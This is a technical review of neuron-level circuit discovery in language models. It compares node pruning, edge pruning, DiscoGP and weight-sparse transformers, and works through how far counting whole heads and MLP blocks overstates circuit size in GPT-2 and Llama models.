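Researchers had already found small groups of important neurons inside blocks. For example, Hanna and colleagues identified ten in GPT-2 small's MLP block 10 for the greater-than task. Arora and colleagues credit Nikankin and colleagues with finding neurons that track parts of the answer to an addition problem, and ran their own version of the experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

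They tested whether any neuron's score depended on the last digit of the answer, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each digit, they measured how well a neuron's score separated sums ending in that digit from all the others, where 0.5 is chance and 0 or 1 is perfect. Every digit had at least one neuron at 0.9 or above, or at 0.1 or below. One neuron in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1.

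As a check, they looked for neurons that tracked remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which are unrelated to base-ten notation, every neuron stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Neurons for the tens digit were common but less precise, and may track the approximate size of the sum.

The same neurons are also active outside arithmetic. Arora and colleagues had automatic descriptions of each neuron, based on the text that activates it most, and these usually did not mention arithmetic. One neuron that helps when the answer ends in 7 is described in terms of years and US presidents. Another, which helps when the tens digit is 6, is described in terms of Lyndon B. Johnson. Both descriptions fit a neuron that responds to certain digits, but someone who read only the descriptions would not connect either neuron with addition.

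### Two measuring points in CircuitKIT

Users of a software library may not notice that a default setting determines what counts as a neuron. The CircuitKIT library, from Seth and colleagues, can score whole components or individual neurons, and it can measure an MLP block in two places. By default, it measures the block where it connects to the residual stream, so a "neuron" is one of the coordinates the block reads and writes. The alternative is to measure the hidden layer after the nonlinear function. Seth and colleagues chose the default because it takes less compute and treats MLP blocks and attention in the same way, but they acknowledge that most researchers use "MLP neuron" to mean a hidden unit. One of the library's pruning routes removes hidden neurons, so anyone who plans to use that route should change the default first.

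Seth and colleagues compared the two levels on IOI with Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the MLP blocks at the hidden layer and kept the top 70% of units at each level.

| Level | Scoring method | Units kept | Patching score | Zero-ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | Edge attribution patching | 371 of 528 | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| Whole components | With integrated gradients | 371 of 528 | 1.000 | 0.346 |
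| Neurons | Edge attribution patching | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.893 | −0.350 |
| Neurons | With integrated gradients | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.000 | 0.241 |

A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the altered prompt. The patching score replaces everything outside the circuit with its value on the altered prompt, while the zero-ablation score sets it to 0. Integrated gradients helped more at the neuron level. With plain edge attribution patching and zero ablation, the neuron circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, with a logit difference of −0.57 compared with 1.69 for the full model.

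The experiment cannot test whether whole components overstate how much of the model matters, because it keeps 70% of the units at both levels by design. At that share, the neuron circuits never scored higher than the component circuits, and the neuron circuit did much worse with plain edge attribution patching and zero ablation. The experiment covers one task and one random seed.

The total of 1,179,648 neurons also seems to count each attention head's write to the residual stream as 2,048 separate units, although the text describes an attention neuron as a single channel and each head has only 64 channels. The total works out to 73,728 units for each of the model's 16 layers, which equals the 8,192 hidden neurons plus 2,048, the width of the residual stream, for each of the 32 heads. Eight in nine of the "neurons" in this comparison would then be residual-stream coordinates, whose axes the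 architecture does not fix.

Seth and colleagues also tested whether a circuit that scores well shows which components can be removed. They ranked the heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B with each of ten scoring methods, removed 30% of them in that order, and measured accuracy on a yes/no question-answering task. The methods with better patching scores tended to do worse after removal (rank correlation −0.78). Integrated gradients kept 57.1% of the original accuracy, only slightly more than random removal (51.9%), while a method that learns masks kept 98.6%. This is one model and one task, but it is a good reason to test a pruned model directly instead of trusting the scores used to choose the units.

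### Models trained to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers tried to make a model's units better suited to circuit analysis by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers count each hidden neuron, attention channel, read from a residual coordinate and write to a residual coordinate as a node, and each nonzero weight as an edge. A hidden neuron that reads one coordinate and writes one coordinate therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

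This definition includes residual coordinates, which are poor units in an ordinary model but better ones in a model with sparse weights. Rotating a sparse model's residual stream would fill its matrices with nonzero weights, so training for sparsity favours some axes over others. Each neuron can also read and write only a few coordinates, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

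To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues learned which nodes to keep on each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They removed a node by replacing its value at every token position with its average over the training data. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those they found with the same pruning in ordinary dense models with the same general performance. One circuit for the quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and computes the answer with two hidden neurons and one attention head.

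The 16-fold ratio can't be compared with the 100-fold ratio, because it is between two kinds of model rather than two kinds of unit in one model. The 16-fold ratio does suggest that pruning an ordinary model leaves far more neurons than a simple task would need if the model were organised differently. These sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. They also found that concepts were still spread over several nodes in harder tasks, and that their pruning often left nodes they could remove by hand.

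Using single weights instead of neurons does not help much in ordinary (dense) models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual MLP weights to zero and found the text where this changed the predictions most. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

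### The case for and against neurons

The main argument against using hidden neurons as the unit is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. If a task depends on one concept spread over 300 neurons, pruning will keep all 300. The reduced circuit could still overstate how much the task uses, for the same reason that a circuit of output coordinates does. Pruning hidden neurons shows how many the model can do without, and the number left is an upper limit on how much of the block the task uses.

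Neurons can also score highly for reasons mostly unrelated to the task. In a study of how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand because they appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons probably scored highly because the study used a baseline of 0, so a neuron's constant activity counted toward its score. If the baseline is instead the neuron's value on an altered prompt, a neuron with the same value on both prompts scores exactly zero.

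Some single neurons, however, have clear and specific effects. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues' method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. The 23 neurons were chosen by hand, so they are examples of what neurons can do, not a fair sample of the 257.

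Neurons don't need to have a single meaning to be useful for checking a coarse circuit. Pruning can test whether a task depends on a neuron even if that neuron responds to years, presidents and sums ending in 7. Its other meanings become a problem when someone edits the model, because changing the neuron to affect addition could also change what the model writes about presidents, even if the circuit for addition is as small as pruning can make it.

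## Pruning neurons inside heads and MLP blocks

GPT-2 small has 55,296 channels, hidden neurons and output coordinates, so nobody can try all $2^{55{,}296}$ subsets to find the smallest working circuit. Haider and colleagues search for one with gradient descent. They give every unit a mask, much as Edge Pruning (EP) does for every edge, and train all the masks together while the model's weights stay frozen. They also mask each of the 12 attention blocks, 12 MLP blocks and 144 heads as a whole. That makes 55,464 numbers to train, in a model with about 124 million weights.

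### Mixing two activations

Training uses pairs of prompts, a normal one and its altered partner. The unmodified model runs on both. Its next-token probabilities on the normal prompt are the target for the circuit, and its activations on the altered prompt are the replacement values. The model then runs on the normal prompt with the masks in place, and each unit $i$ passes on

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\,\tilde{x}_i,$$

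where $x_i$ is its normal activation, $\tilde{x}_i$ its activation on the altered prompt, and $z_i$ its mask. A neuron with a normal value of 2, an altered value of 0.5 and a mask of 0.3 would pass on 0.95.

A hidden neuron's signal goes through more than one mask. Let $h_j$ and $\tilde{h}_j$ be neuron $j$'s two activations, $W_{kj}$ the weight from that neuron to output coordinate $k$, and $\tilde{m}_k$ the coordinate's value on the altered prompt. If the neuron masks $z_j$, the coordinate mask $z_k$ and the block mask $z_B$ act in turn, the block adds

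$$\tilde{m}_k + z_B\, z_k \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j\,(h_j - \tilde{h}_j)$$

to coordinate $k$ of the residual stream. With all three kinds of mask at 0.5, one eighth of the difference between the two prompts gets through. A neuron with the same value on both prompts adds nothing to the sum, so training will tend to prune it.

After training, Haider and colleagues set each mask to 0 or 1, then switch off every channel in a pruned head and every hidden neuron in a pruned MLP block, even those with a mask of 1. This step cannot change what the circuit computes, because $z_B = 0$ already cancels the whole sum in the formula. It only corrects the count, which would otherwise include neurons in blocks that the circuit no longer uses.

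They start from the whole model. To check an existing coarse circuit, one could instead fix the masks at 0 for the heads and blocks outside it and train the remaining masks. Their published results do not include this variation.

### Hard Concrete gates

The masks have to end up at 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs values that vary continuously. Letting each mask take any value from 0 to 1 and penalizing the sum of the masks makes training possible, but the penalty also shrinks the masks of units the task needs, which weakens the signal those units pass on.

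Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, proposed a random gate that avoids this. They wanted to remove weights and neurons from a network during training, to make it faster and less prone to overfitting. Each gate has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$. Every time the model runs, the gate draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

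$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)\big).$$

Haider and colleagues use $\beta = 0.66$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. The sigmoid in the first step gives a value between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher when $\log\alpha$ is higher. The second step stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The stretch lets the gate close completely, where otherwise it could only get close to 0. With these values, a gate at $\log\alpha = 0$ closes completely on 17% of runs and opens completely on another 17%.

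Take a gate at $\log\alpha = -1$. For the middle draw, $u = 0.5$, the random part is 0, so

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}(-1/0.66) = 0.180, \qquad z = 0.180 \times 1.2 - 0.1 = 0.116.$$

The unit's output mixes about 12% of its normal activation with 88% of its activation on the altered prompt. Any draw below 0.36 closes this gate, and any draw above 0.93 opens it fully. The gate's average value over all draws is about 0.29.

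The randomness keeps training from getting stuck. A fully closed gate gets no gradient from the task loss, so training can't tell whether opening it would help. Because each run draws a new $u$, most gates are open at least some of the time, and the gradient can still raise their values.

### The loss

The loss has three terms. The first is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities $P_m$ and the circuit's probabilities $P_c$,

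$$D_{KL}(P_m \,\|\, P_c) = \sum_v P_m(v) \log\frac{P_m(v)}{P_c(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. This keeps the circuit close to the full model on all continuations, including those the task does not ask about.

The second term rewards the circuit for scoring the right answer above the wrong one by a margin. KL divergence alone can be low even when the circuit picks the wrong answer, if the full model's preference is weak. For example, if the full model gives "Mary" 50% and "John" 45%, and the circuit gives them 45% and 50%, the circuit picks the wrong name but the KL divergence is only 0.005.

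The margin term trains the masks to do the task well, although the aim is to copy the model. A circuit can satisfy it by giving the right answer a larger margin than the model does. In one of Haider and colleagues' IOI experiments, the circuit's logit difference was 7.92, more than twice the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the full model, though on different prompts. The KL term counteracts this, but clearly not enough to prevent it.

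The third term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by a constant $\lambda$. It builds on the chance that each gate is open, for which Louizos and colleagues derived a simple expression:

$$P(z > 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha + 1.58).$$

The sum of these chances is the expected number of open gates. Gradient descent can reduce this expected number because it changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$, but not the actual number, which changes in whole steps.

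Two thirds of the masks belong to hidden neurons, so a plain sum of the penalties would mostly measure hidden neurons. Haider and colleagues therefore scale the penalty for each kind of unit to lie between 0 and 1, then rescale across the kinds. If the first step divides by the number of units, closing one of the 12 MLP blocks reduces the penalty by as much as closing 3,072 hidden neurons. Louizos and colleagues get the same ratio by weighting a gate shared by a group by the number of members in the group.

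The first version of the study used a loss with six separate coefficients, ranging from 0.1 for MLP blocks to 5 for hidden neurons. Replacing them with one $\lambda$ leaves less room to tune the result. But the scaling still determines how the method balances pruning blocks against pruning neurons, so a different scaling could give a different circuit.

### Rounding the masks

Training produces a value of $\log\alpha$ for each unit. The final circuit includes the units whose gates are more likely to be open than closed, which by the expression above are those with $\log\alpha$ greater than about −1.58.

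This is a generous rule. The table below works out what happens at five values of $\log\alpha$ with the study's constants.

| $\log\alpha$ | Chance that the gate is open | Gate at the middle draw | Final mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 64% | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0 | 83% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 97% | 1 | 1 |

The unit at $\log\alpha = -1$ had an average gate of 0.29 during training, but after rounding it passes on all of its normal activation. If 100 neurons in a block sit at that value, rounding makes their combined signal about 3.4 times as strong as its training average. A neuron at $\log\alpha = -2$ was open on 40% of training runs and is now always closed. Training never ran the rounded circuit, which may do better or worse than the last training figures suggest, so anyone using this method has to score it again with every mask at exactly 0 or 1.

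If many gates finish near the cut-off, the number of units kept also depends on the rounding rule. For EP, Bhaskar and colleagues average all the masks and choose the cut-off that keeps that share of them. With 100 masks averaging 0.29, their rule would keep 29, whereas the rule above could keep all 100. This is less of a problem for claims about unnecessary neurons, because a rule that keeps more units would lead someone to understate how many neurons the task can do without.

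Two alternatives avoid rounding up weak gates. Louizos and colleagues replace the random gate with a fixed value, without rounding it, and multiply the weight by that value, which is 0.22 at $\log\alpha = -1$. This works if the goal is a smaller network, but a circuit is hard to interpret when one of its units is 22% present. Gao and colleagues, who pruned weight-sparse models, use a step function, so each mask is 0 or 1 whenever the model runs. A step function has no useful slope, so for training they substitute the slope of a sigmoid. Their final circuit is the one they trained, but the gradient is approximate, and Louizos and colleagues had rejected a similar trick because it gives biased gradients.

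### Choosing λ

A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. Haider and colleagues chose a value between 0.7 and 0.95 for each task and model, based on a few preliminary runs. They also varied $\lambda$ systematically on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B and recorded accuracy, KL divergence and the share of parameters removed. On GPT-2 small, performance stayed steady until $\lambda$ reached about 0.975, then fell sharply. On Llama 3.2 1B, the limit was close to 0.85, so a value that works well for GPT-2 small can ruin a circuit in Llama. Within each model, the limit was fairly stable across tasks.

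A value of $\lambda$ well below the limit is safer for checking a coarse circuit. Neurons pruned even at a low $\lambda$ are better evidence that the coarse circuit overstated the block's size than neurons pruned only when performance is about to collapse. It also helps to report how many neurons remain at several values of $\lambda$, because a single count depends on the chosen value as well as the task.

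A fixed $\lambda$ lets both the size and the quality of the circuit vary, which makes it hard to compare circuits for two tasks. EP controls the size instead. Bhaskar and colleagues add the term

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the share of edges removed so far and $t$ is the target, which rises during training. The two constants adjust themselves to keep $s$ near $t$. Runs usually end slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting it above 1, which no circuit can reach.

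Gao and colleagues choose a target loss, 0.15 in most of their experiments, and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. This comes closest to measuring how many neurons a task needs. One can approximate it with node pruning by trying several values of $\lambda$ and keeping the smallest circuit that passes a performance test chosen in advance.

### How much data to train on

Haider and colleagues trained on 200 examples for IOI and 150 each for the pronoun and greater-than tasks, in batches of 32 for 500 epochs (passes through the data). For IOI, that is about 3,500 training steps. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.03 and a maximum length of 64 tokens.

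These datasets are small, but the tasks come from templates and the prompts resemble one another. Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much extra data helps EP on IOI while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Most of the benefit came from the first 200 examples. The KL divergence was 0.25 with 200 examples, 0.22 with 400 and 0.20 with 100,000.

That result may not carry over to neurons. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between heads and blocks, while node pruning trains 55,464 masks, or 277 for every IOI training prompt. With so many masks, training could keep neurons that help with the names in the training data and prune others that the model needs for different names. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work scored circuits on the same examples used to find them. They kept separate test sets, with 36,084 prompts for IOI, and this matters more for neurons. Test prompts with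 new names and new sentence templates would be a harder check than more prompts of the same kind.

### What replaces a pruned unit

Corrupted-input patching requires a suitable altered prompt for every training prompt, as Makou and colleagues point out. Such prompts are easy to make for IOI, where one can swap the names. They are much harder to make for a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request, where the minimal change is less clear.

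Zero ablation needs no altered prompts and is closer to deleting the neuron. In the formula for the MLP block, the term $h_j - \tilde{h}_j$ becomes $h_j$, so a neuron with the same large value on both prompts now matters. This makes zero ablation useful to someone who plans to shrink the model by removing neurons. The altered prompt is better for explaining how the model picks one answer over another, because it leaves the model's constant background activity in place.

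Pruning tests a circuit only against the replacement values used for the removed parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows this in networks built of filters. One search used zero ablation and another used mean ablation, and each accepted a circuit if its output scores stayed within a fixed distance of the full network's. A third search used a verification program to prove that the scores would stay within that distance for every replacement value in a continuous range. Many circuits from the first two searches failed when tested across the same range. The verified circuits passed every time and were about the same size, although finding them took more compute.

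The experiment did not include corrupted-input patching, so it does not show that Haider and colleagues' circuits would fail too. Proofs of this kind still take a lot of compute, but a circuit pruned with one set of altered prompts can be tested with less compute by scoring it again with a second set, and then with mean ablation. If a pruned neuron seemed unnecessary only because of the first set, performance will drop.

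### Time and memory

For GPT-2 small, Haider and colleagues report these costs:

| Method | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33 GB |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 73 GB |

The times for EP and edge attribution patching (EAP) match, to the second, those that Bhaskar and colleagues published for 200 IOI examples on an H100 graphics card. Haider and colleagues probably reused those times but ran their own experiments on an A100, an older and slower card. If so, the times are not directly comparable, and the table understates node pruning's speed advantage over EP. Both methods train for a similar number of steps, about 3,500 and 3,000, so a step takes roughly a tenth of a second with node pruning and about nine tenths with EP.

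A node mask acts once, where the unit produces its activation, and the masked activation can be added to the residual stream as usual. Node pruning therefore avoids the extra storage that EP needs for its edge masks.

EAP's 73 GB is less informative because it was measured with all the examples in one batch, while node pruning used batches of 32. If memory grows in proportion to batch size, EAP would need about 12 GB for 32 examples. It would still use more memory than node pruning, but it is about 17 times as fast. Gu and colleagues' combination of EAP and EP is slower than node pruning, though they timed it separately.

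Node pruning should also scale well. Llama 3.1 8B has about 64 times as many weights as GPT-2 small but only 13 times as many units to mask (roughly 722,000). The weights then take up most of the memory. The published set-up loads the model twice, once with masks and once without, to compute the KL term. The second copy is negligible for GPT-2 small, but for Llama 3.1 8B it adds about 16 GB even at two bytes per weight.

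### Which units are connected

Node pruning produces a list of the units it keeps, but Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not show which units exchange information, or in which direction. For example, if the list includes a Name Mover head and an S-Inhibition head from the IOI circuit, the masks do not show that the S-Inhibition head influences the Name Mover head.

Pruning edges afterwards can recover some of this. Haider and colleagues did this for two of their GPT-2 small circuits. For IOI, the share of edges removed rose from 93.4% to 97.1%, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. For the pronoun task, the share rose from 95.2% to 98.8%, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 97.6%. The extra step takes little extra memory because few nodes are left. It added 1.3 GB on IOI, and on the pronoun task it needed less memory than the node pruning had.

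The DiscoGP paper claims that its result beats the methods it compares against, but its own figures don't fully support this. DiscoGP removed 98.49% of the edges on IOI, and EP removed 98.88% on the pronoun task. The more useful result is that the two kinds of pruning work together with little drawback.

These percentages describe edges between whole heads and blocks, so the combined circuit doesn't show which of a block's remaining hidden neurons a later block uses. Training masks on links between individual neurons would show this, but it would require far more masks.

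## Counting how much smaller the circuit becomes

In the final version of their study, Haider and colleagues report that node pruning removes 73.6% of GPT-2 small's hidden neurons on the IOI task. Some of those neurons are in MLP blocks that were dropped whole, which a coarse method could also do. The rest were pruned from blocks that stay in the circuit, and only their removal shows how much a coarse circuit overstates the size of its components.

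### Circuit sizes on GPT-2 small

The table gives the share of each kind of unit that node pruning removes from the whole model.

| Unit | IOI | Gendered pronouns | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 50.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Attention heads | 76.4% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| MLP blocks | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Head channels | 84.6% | 86.5% | 95.2% |
| Hidden neurons | 73.6% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
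| MLP output coordinates | 59.9% | 86.3% | 83.7% |

Across all layers, the IOI circuit keeps 14,855 of the model's 55,296 smaller units, the pronoun circuit keeps 5,798, and the greater-than circuit keeps 5,311.

The three circuits occupy different parts of the model. The IOI circuit has MLP blocks in layers 0, 1, 5, 6, 8 and 11, and attention heads in layers 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The pronoun circuit has heads in every layer except 1 and 2, but MLP blocks only in layers 0, 3 and 7. The greater-than circuit has nothing in layers 2 to 5. Haider and colleagues suggest that information about the year skips those layers and that later ones pick it up.

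The paper's layer-by-layer counts are a safer guide than its prose, which does not always match them. It describes the pronoun circuit as localized, late-layer processing, but about half of the circuit's hidden neurons are in the first MLP block. An appendix describes the IOI circuit's MLP blocks as active across nearly the whole depth of the model, but half of them have been removed.

The IOI circuit also leaves out heads that Wang and colleagues identified as important in their manual analysis. It has no attention heads in layer 8, which contains two of the four S-Inhibition heads (8.6 and 8.10), and none in layer 11, which contains one of the two Negative Name Movers. The two studies used different prompts, so these omissions are not necessarily mistakes, but they account for part of the circuit's small size.

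### Whole blocks versus neurons inside them

Suppose a model has $B$ MLP blocks with $n$ hidden neurons each, and the circuit keeps $b$ of the blocks and $k$ of the neurons. The share of hidden neurons removed is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{b}{B}\right) + \frac{b}{B}\left(1 - \frac{k}{bn}\right).$$

The first term comes from removing whole blocks, the second from pruning inside the blocks that remain. The last bracket is the within-component sparsity, the share of neurons pruned inside kept components. For IOI, $B = 12$, $b = 6$, $n = 3{,}072$ and $k = 9{,}735$, which gives

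$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.472 = 0.736.$$

So 50 of the 73.6 percentage points come from the six missing blocks and 23.6 from inside the other six. Haider and colleagues do not report this split. The figures in the next table are calculated from their layer-by-layer counts.

| Kept by the circuit | IOI | Gendered pronouns | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Hidden neurons in those blocks | 9,735 of 18,432 (53%) | 3,291 of 9,216 (36%) | 3,366 of 18,432 (18%) |
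| Output coordinates in those blocks | 3,699 of 4,608 (80%) | 1,261 of 2,304 (55%) | 1,506 of 4,608 (33%) |
| Attention heads | 34 of 144 | 32 of 144 | 9 of 144 |
| Channels in those heads | 1,421 of 2,176 (65%) | 1,246 of 2,048 (61%) | 439 of 576 (76%) |

The pronoun and greater-than circuits both lose about 91% of their hidden neurons, but they differ in how much of that comes from removing whole blocks and how much from pruning inside the remaining ones. For pronouns, removing whole blocks accounts for 75 percentage points and pruning inside the rest for 16. For greater-than, the figures are 50 and 41. A coarse circuit that kept the same blocks would therefore overcount hidden neurons by a factor of 2.8 for pronouns, which keeps three blocks, and 5.5 for greater-than, which keeps six. For IOI the factor is 1.9.

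For head channels, the factors are 1.5 for IOI, 1.6 for pronouns and 1.3 for greater-than. Most of the reduction in attention comes from dropping whole heads. On IOI, this accounts for 76.4 of the 84.6 points. The channel figures are also harder to interpret than the neuron figures, because the architecture does not fix a head's axes.

On GPT-2 small, coarse units overstate the number of hidden neurons in the final circuits by a factor of roughly 2 to 5, and the number of head channels by a factor of less than 2. In the first version of the study, Haider and colleagues suggested that coarse units might overestimate a circuit's size "by orders of magnitude". A larger factor appears only in comparison with a method that keeps every MLP block, such as Edge Pruning (EP). EP keeps 3.8 times as many hidden neurons as node pruning on IOI and about 11 times as many on each of the other two tasks,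 but much of the difference arises because node pruning removes whole MLP blocks.

The true overcount could still be larger, because the rounding rule uses a loose standard for keeping neurons. Arora and colleagues' count of about 200 hidden neurons for subject-verb agreement would fit the original phrase better, but it is not comparable with these counts.

### What a coarse-only search would keep

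These factors compare each reduced circuit with its outline, meaning the complete heads and blocks that it touches. A search restricted to whole components might settle on a different outline. It might remove more blocks, because it has to keep or remove each one whole, while training with neuron masks can keep just part of a block. Or it might remove fewer, because neuron masks help training find what the circuit can do without.

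Yu and colleagues tested a baseline close to a coarse-only search. It gives all the weights in an attention head one shared mask, so the whole head is either kept or removed, and they extended it to MLP blocks. It removed only 16.1% of the nodes on IOI, at 99.2% accuracy, and 61.5% on a set of grammatical agreement tasks. Yu and colleagues counted nodes differently and used zero ablation, so these figures cannot replace the missing control, which would use Haider and colleagues' own training set-up with the neuron masks fixed at 1. Comparing the control's circuit with the full method's, at equal performance, would show how much smaller pruning neurons makes a circuit.

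### The overcount varies between blocks

An average over a circuit's blocks hides large differences between them. In the pronoun circuit, the MLP block in layer 0 keeps 55% of its hidden neurons, the block in layer 3 keeps 34% and the block in layer 7 keeps 18%. Counting whole blocks therefore overstates the size of the layer 7 block by a factor of about 5.6, compared with about 1.8 for the layer 0 block. For anyone who plans to edit one block, the figure for that block is more useful than the average.

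The first MLP block keeps more hidden neurons after pruning than any other block in nine of the ten circuits that Haider and colleagues report across four models. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on the pronoun task. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the first block is the only MLP block in GPT-2 small whose removal alone badly damages IOI. In GPT-2 XL, the first block keeps 5,851 of its 6,400 hidden neurons on IOI, so counting the whole block overstates its size by only 9%. Block 40 of the same model keeps 414 neurons on the pronoun task, so counting the whole block overstates its size by a factor of about 15.

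### DiscoGP's pruning inside heads

DiscoGP gives a second measurement of how much of a head a task needs, using a different kind of pruning and zero ablation. By Haider and colleagues' count, its IOI circuit keeps 59 heads and 1,895 of their 3,776 channels, or 50%. Node pruning kept 65% of the channels in its 34 heads. The two methods keep different numbers of heads for IOI, but with both, counting whole heads overstates the number of channels by a factor of 2 or less.

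DiscoGP's cuts are concentrated in the early and middle layers:

| Layers | Heads kept | Channels kept in those heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 16 | 531 of 1,024 (52%) |
| 2–8 | 25 | 297 of 1,600 (19%) |
| 9–11 | 18 | 1,067 of 1,152 (93%) |

In layer 3, the circuit keeps one head, and only one of that head's 64 channels. Counting the whole head would overstate its size in the circuit by a factor of 64, though only a few cases in the model are this extreme. The heads kept in layers 9 and 10, which include the Name Movers, are mostly intact.

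On the pronoun task, DiscoGP keeps 124 heads and removes only two of their 7,936 channels. On greater-than it keeps 61% of the channels in 42 heads, but that circuit gets only about 62% of prompts right, so we can learn little from its size about what the task needs. Of the three DiscoGP circuits, only the one for IOI is good evidence about channels.

### Larger models

Haider and colleagues also pruned Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on two of the tasks, and GPT-2 XL on all three. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, each with 25 heads and 6,400 hidden neurons. The percentages in the table are again calculated from the layer-by-layer counts.

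| Model | Task | MLP blocks kept | Hidden neurons kept in those blocks | Heads kept | Channels kept in those heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IOI | 12 of 16 | 23,193 (24%) | 58 of 512 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pronouns | 10 of 16 | 25,320 (31%) | 32 of 512 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IOI | 23 of 32 | 93,803 (28%) | 92 of 1,024 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pronouns | 19 of 32 | 87,728 (32%) | 56 of 1,024 | 68% |
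| GPT-2 XL | IOI | 34 of 48 | 83,706 (38%) | 260 of 1,200 | 60% |
| GPT-2 XL | Pronouns | 21 of 48 | 20,213 (15%) | 64 of 1,200 | 70% |
| GPT-2 XL | Greater-than | 24 of 48 | 73,189 (48%) | 100 of 1,200 | 97% |

The pattern from GPT-2 small mostly holds. In the Llama circuits, a coarse count overstates hidden neurons by a factor of 3.1 to 4.2 and head channels by about 1.5. In GPT-2 XL, the factor for hidden neurons ranges from 2.1 to 6.6. None of the ten circuits reaches a factor of 10 inside its kept blocks.

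Of the task circuits compared, the greater-than circuit loses the largest share of the neurons inside its blocks on GPT-2 small but the smallest share on GPT-2 XL. The reduction factor measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the factor for the same task on another, even within the same model family.

Haider and colleagues conclude that larger models generally allow equally strong or stronger pruning, and that scale adds redundancy. On IOI, the share of attention heads pruned does rise, from 88.7% in the 1B Llama to 91.0% in the 8B one. But the share of hidden MLP neurons pruned falls from 82.3% to 79.6%, and the share of MLP output coordinates pruned falls from 76.5% to 65.1%.

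The number of neurons in a circuit grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5 times as many hidden neurons as Llama 3.2 1B, and its circuits keep 4.0 times as many on IOI and 3.5 times as many on pronouns. GPT-2 XL has 8.3 times as many as GPT-2 small and keeps 8.6 times as many on IOI. If picking the right name took a roughly fixed number of neurons, the larger models' circuits would contain a much smaller share of the total. Larger models may spread the same work over more neurons. Or the method may tend to stop after removing a certain share, regardless of what the task needs, in which case the number of neurons left reflects the training set-up as much as the model.

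The head-channel results are weak evidence for the second explanation. All four Llama circuits keep between 67% and 69% of the channels in their remaining heads, across two tasks and two models of very different size. Two unrelated tasks needing nearly the same share of a head would be a coincidence. Repeating the runs with different starting values for the masks, or a different rounding cut-off, would test this explanation.

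### Greater-than on GPT-2 XL

The greater-than circuit for GPT-2 XL is the clearest case against the claim that coarse units overstate a circuit's size. Pruning removes 44 of the 48 attention blocks completely. The other four, in layers 23, 25, 26 and 28, each keep all 25 heads and 1,553 to 1,562 of their 1,600 channels. Describing the attention part of this circuit as "four attention blocks" would therefore overcount its channels by less than 3%.

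The MLP blocks are also pruned less internally than in GPT-2 small. The circuit keeps 24 of them, in layers 0 to 5, 8, 9 and 30 to 45, and at least 93% of the output coordinates in each, compared with 33% on average for the same task in GPT-2 small. Inside the kept components, only hidden neurons are pruned substantially, and even of those about 48% remain.

Haider and colleagues take the four attention layers as a sign that the computation is highly localized and as further evidence that numerical reasoning relies on a few specialized layers. That reading fits the layers they removed, but it doesn't explain why every head in the remaining layers should matter when GPT-2 small can do the task with nine heads in total.

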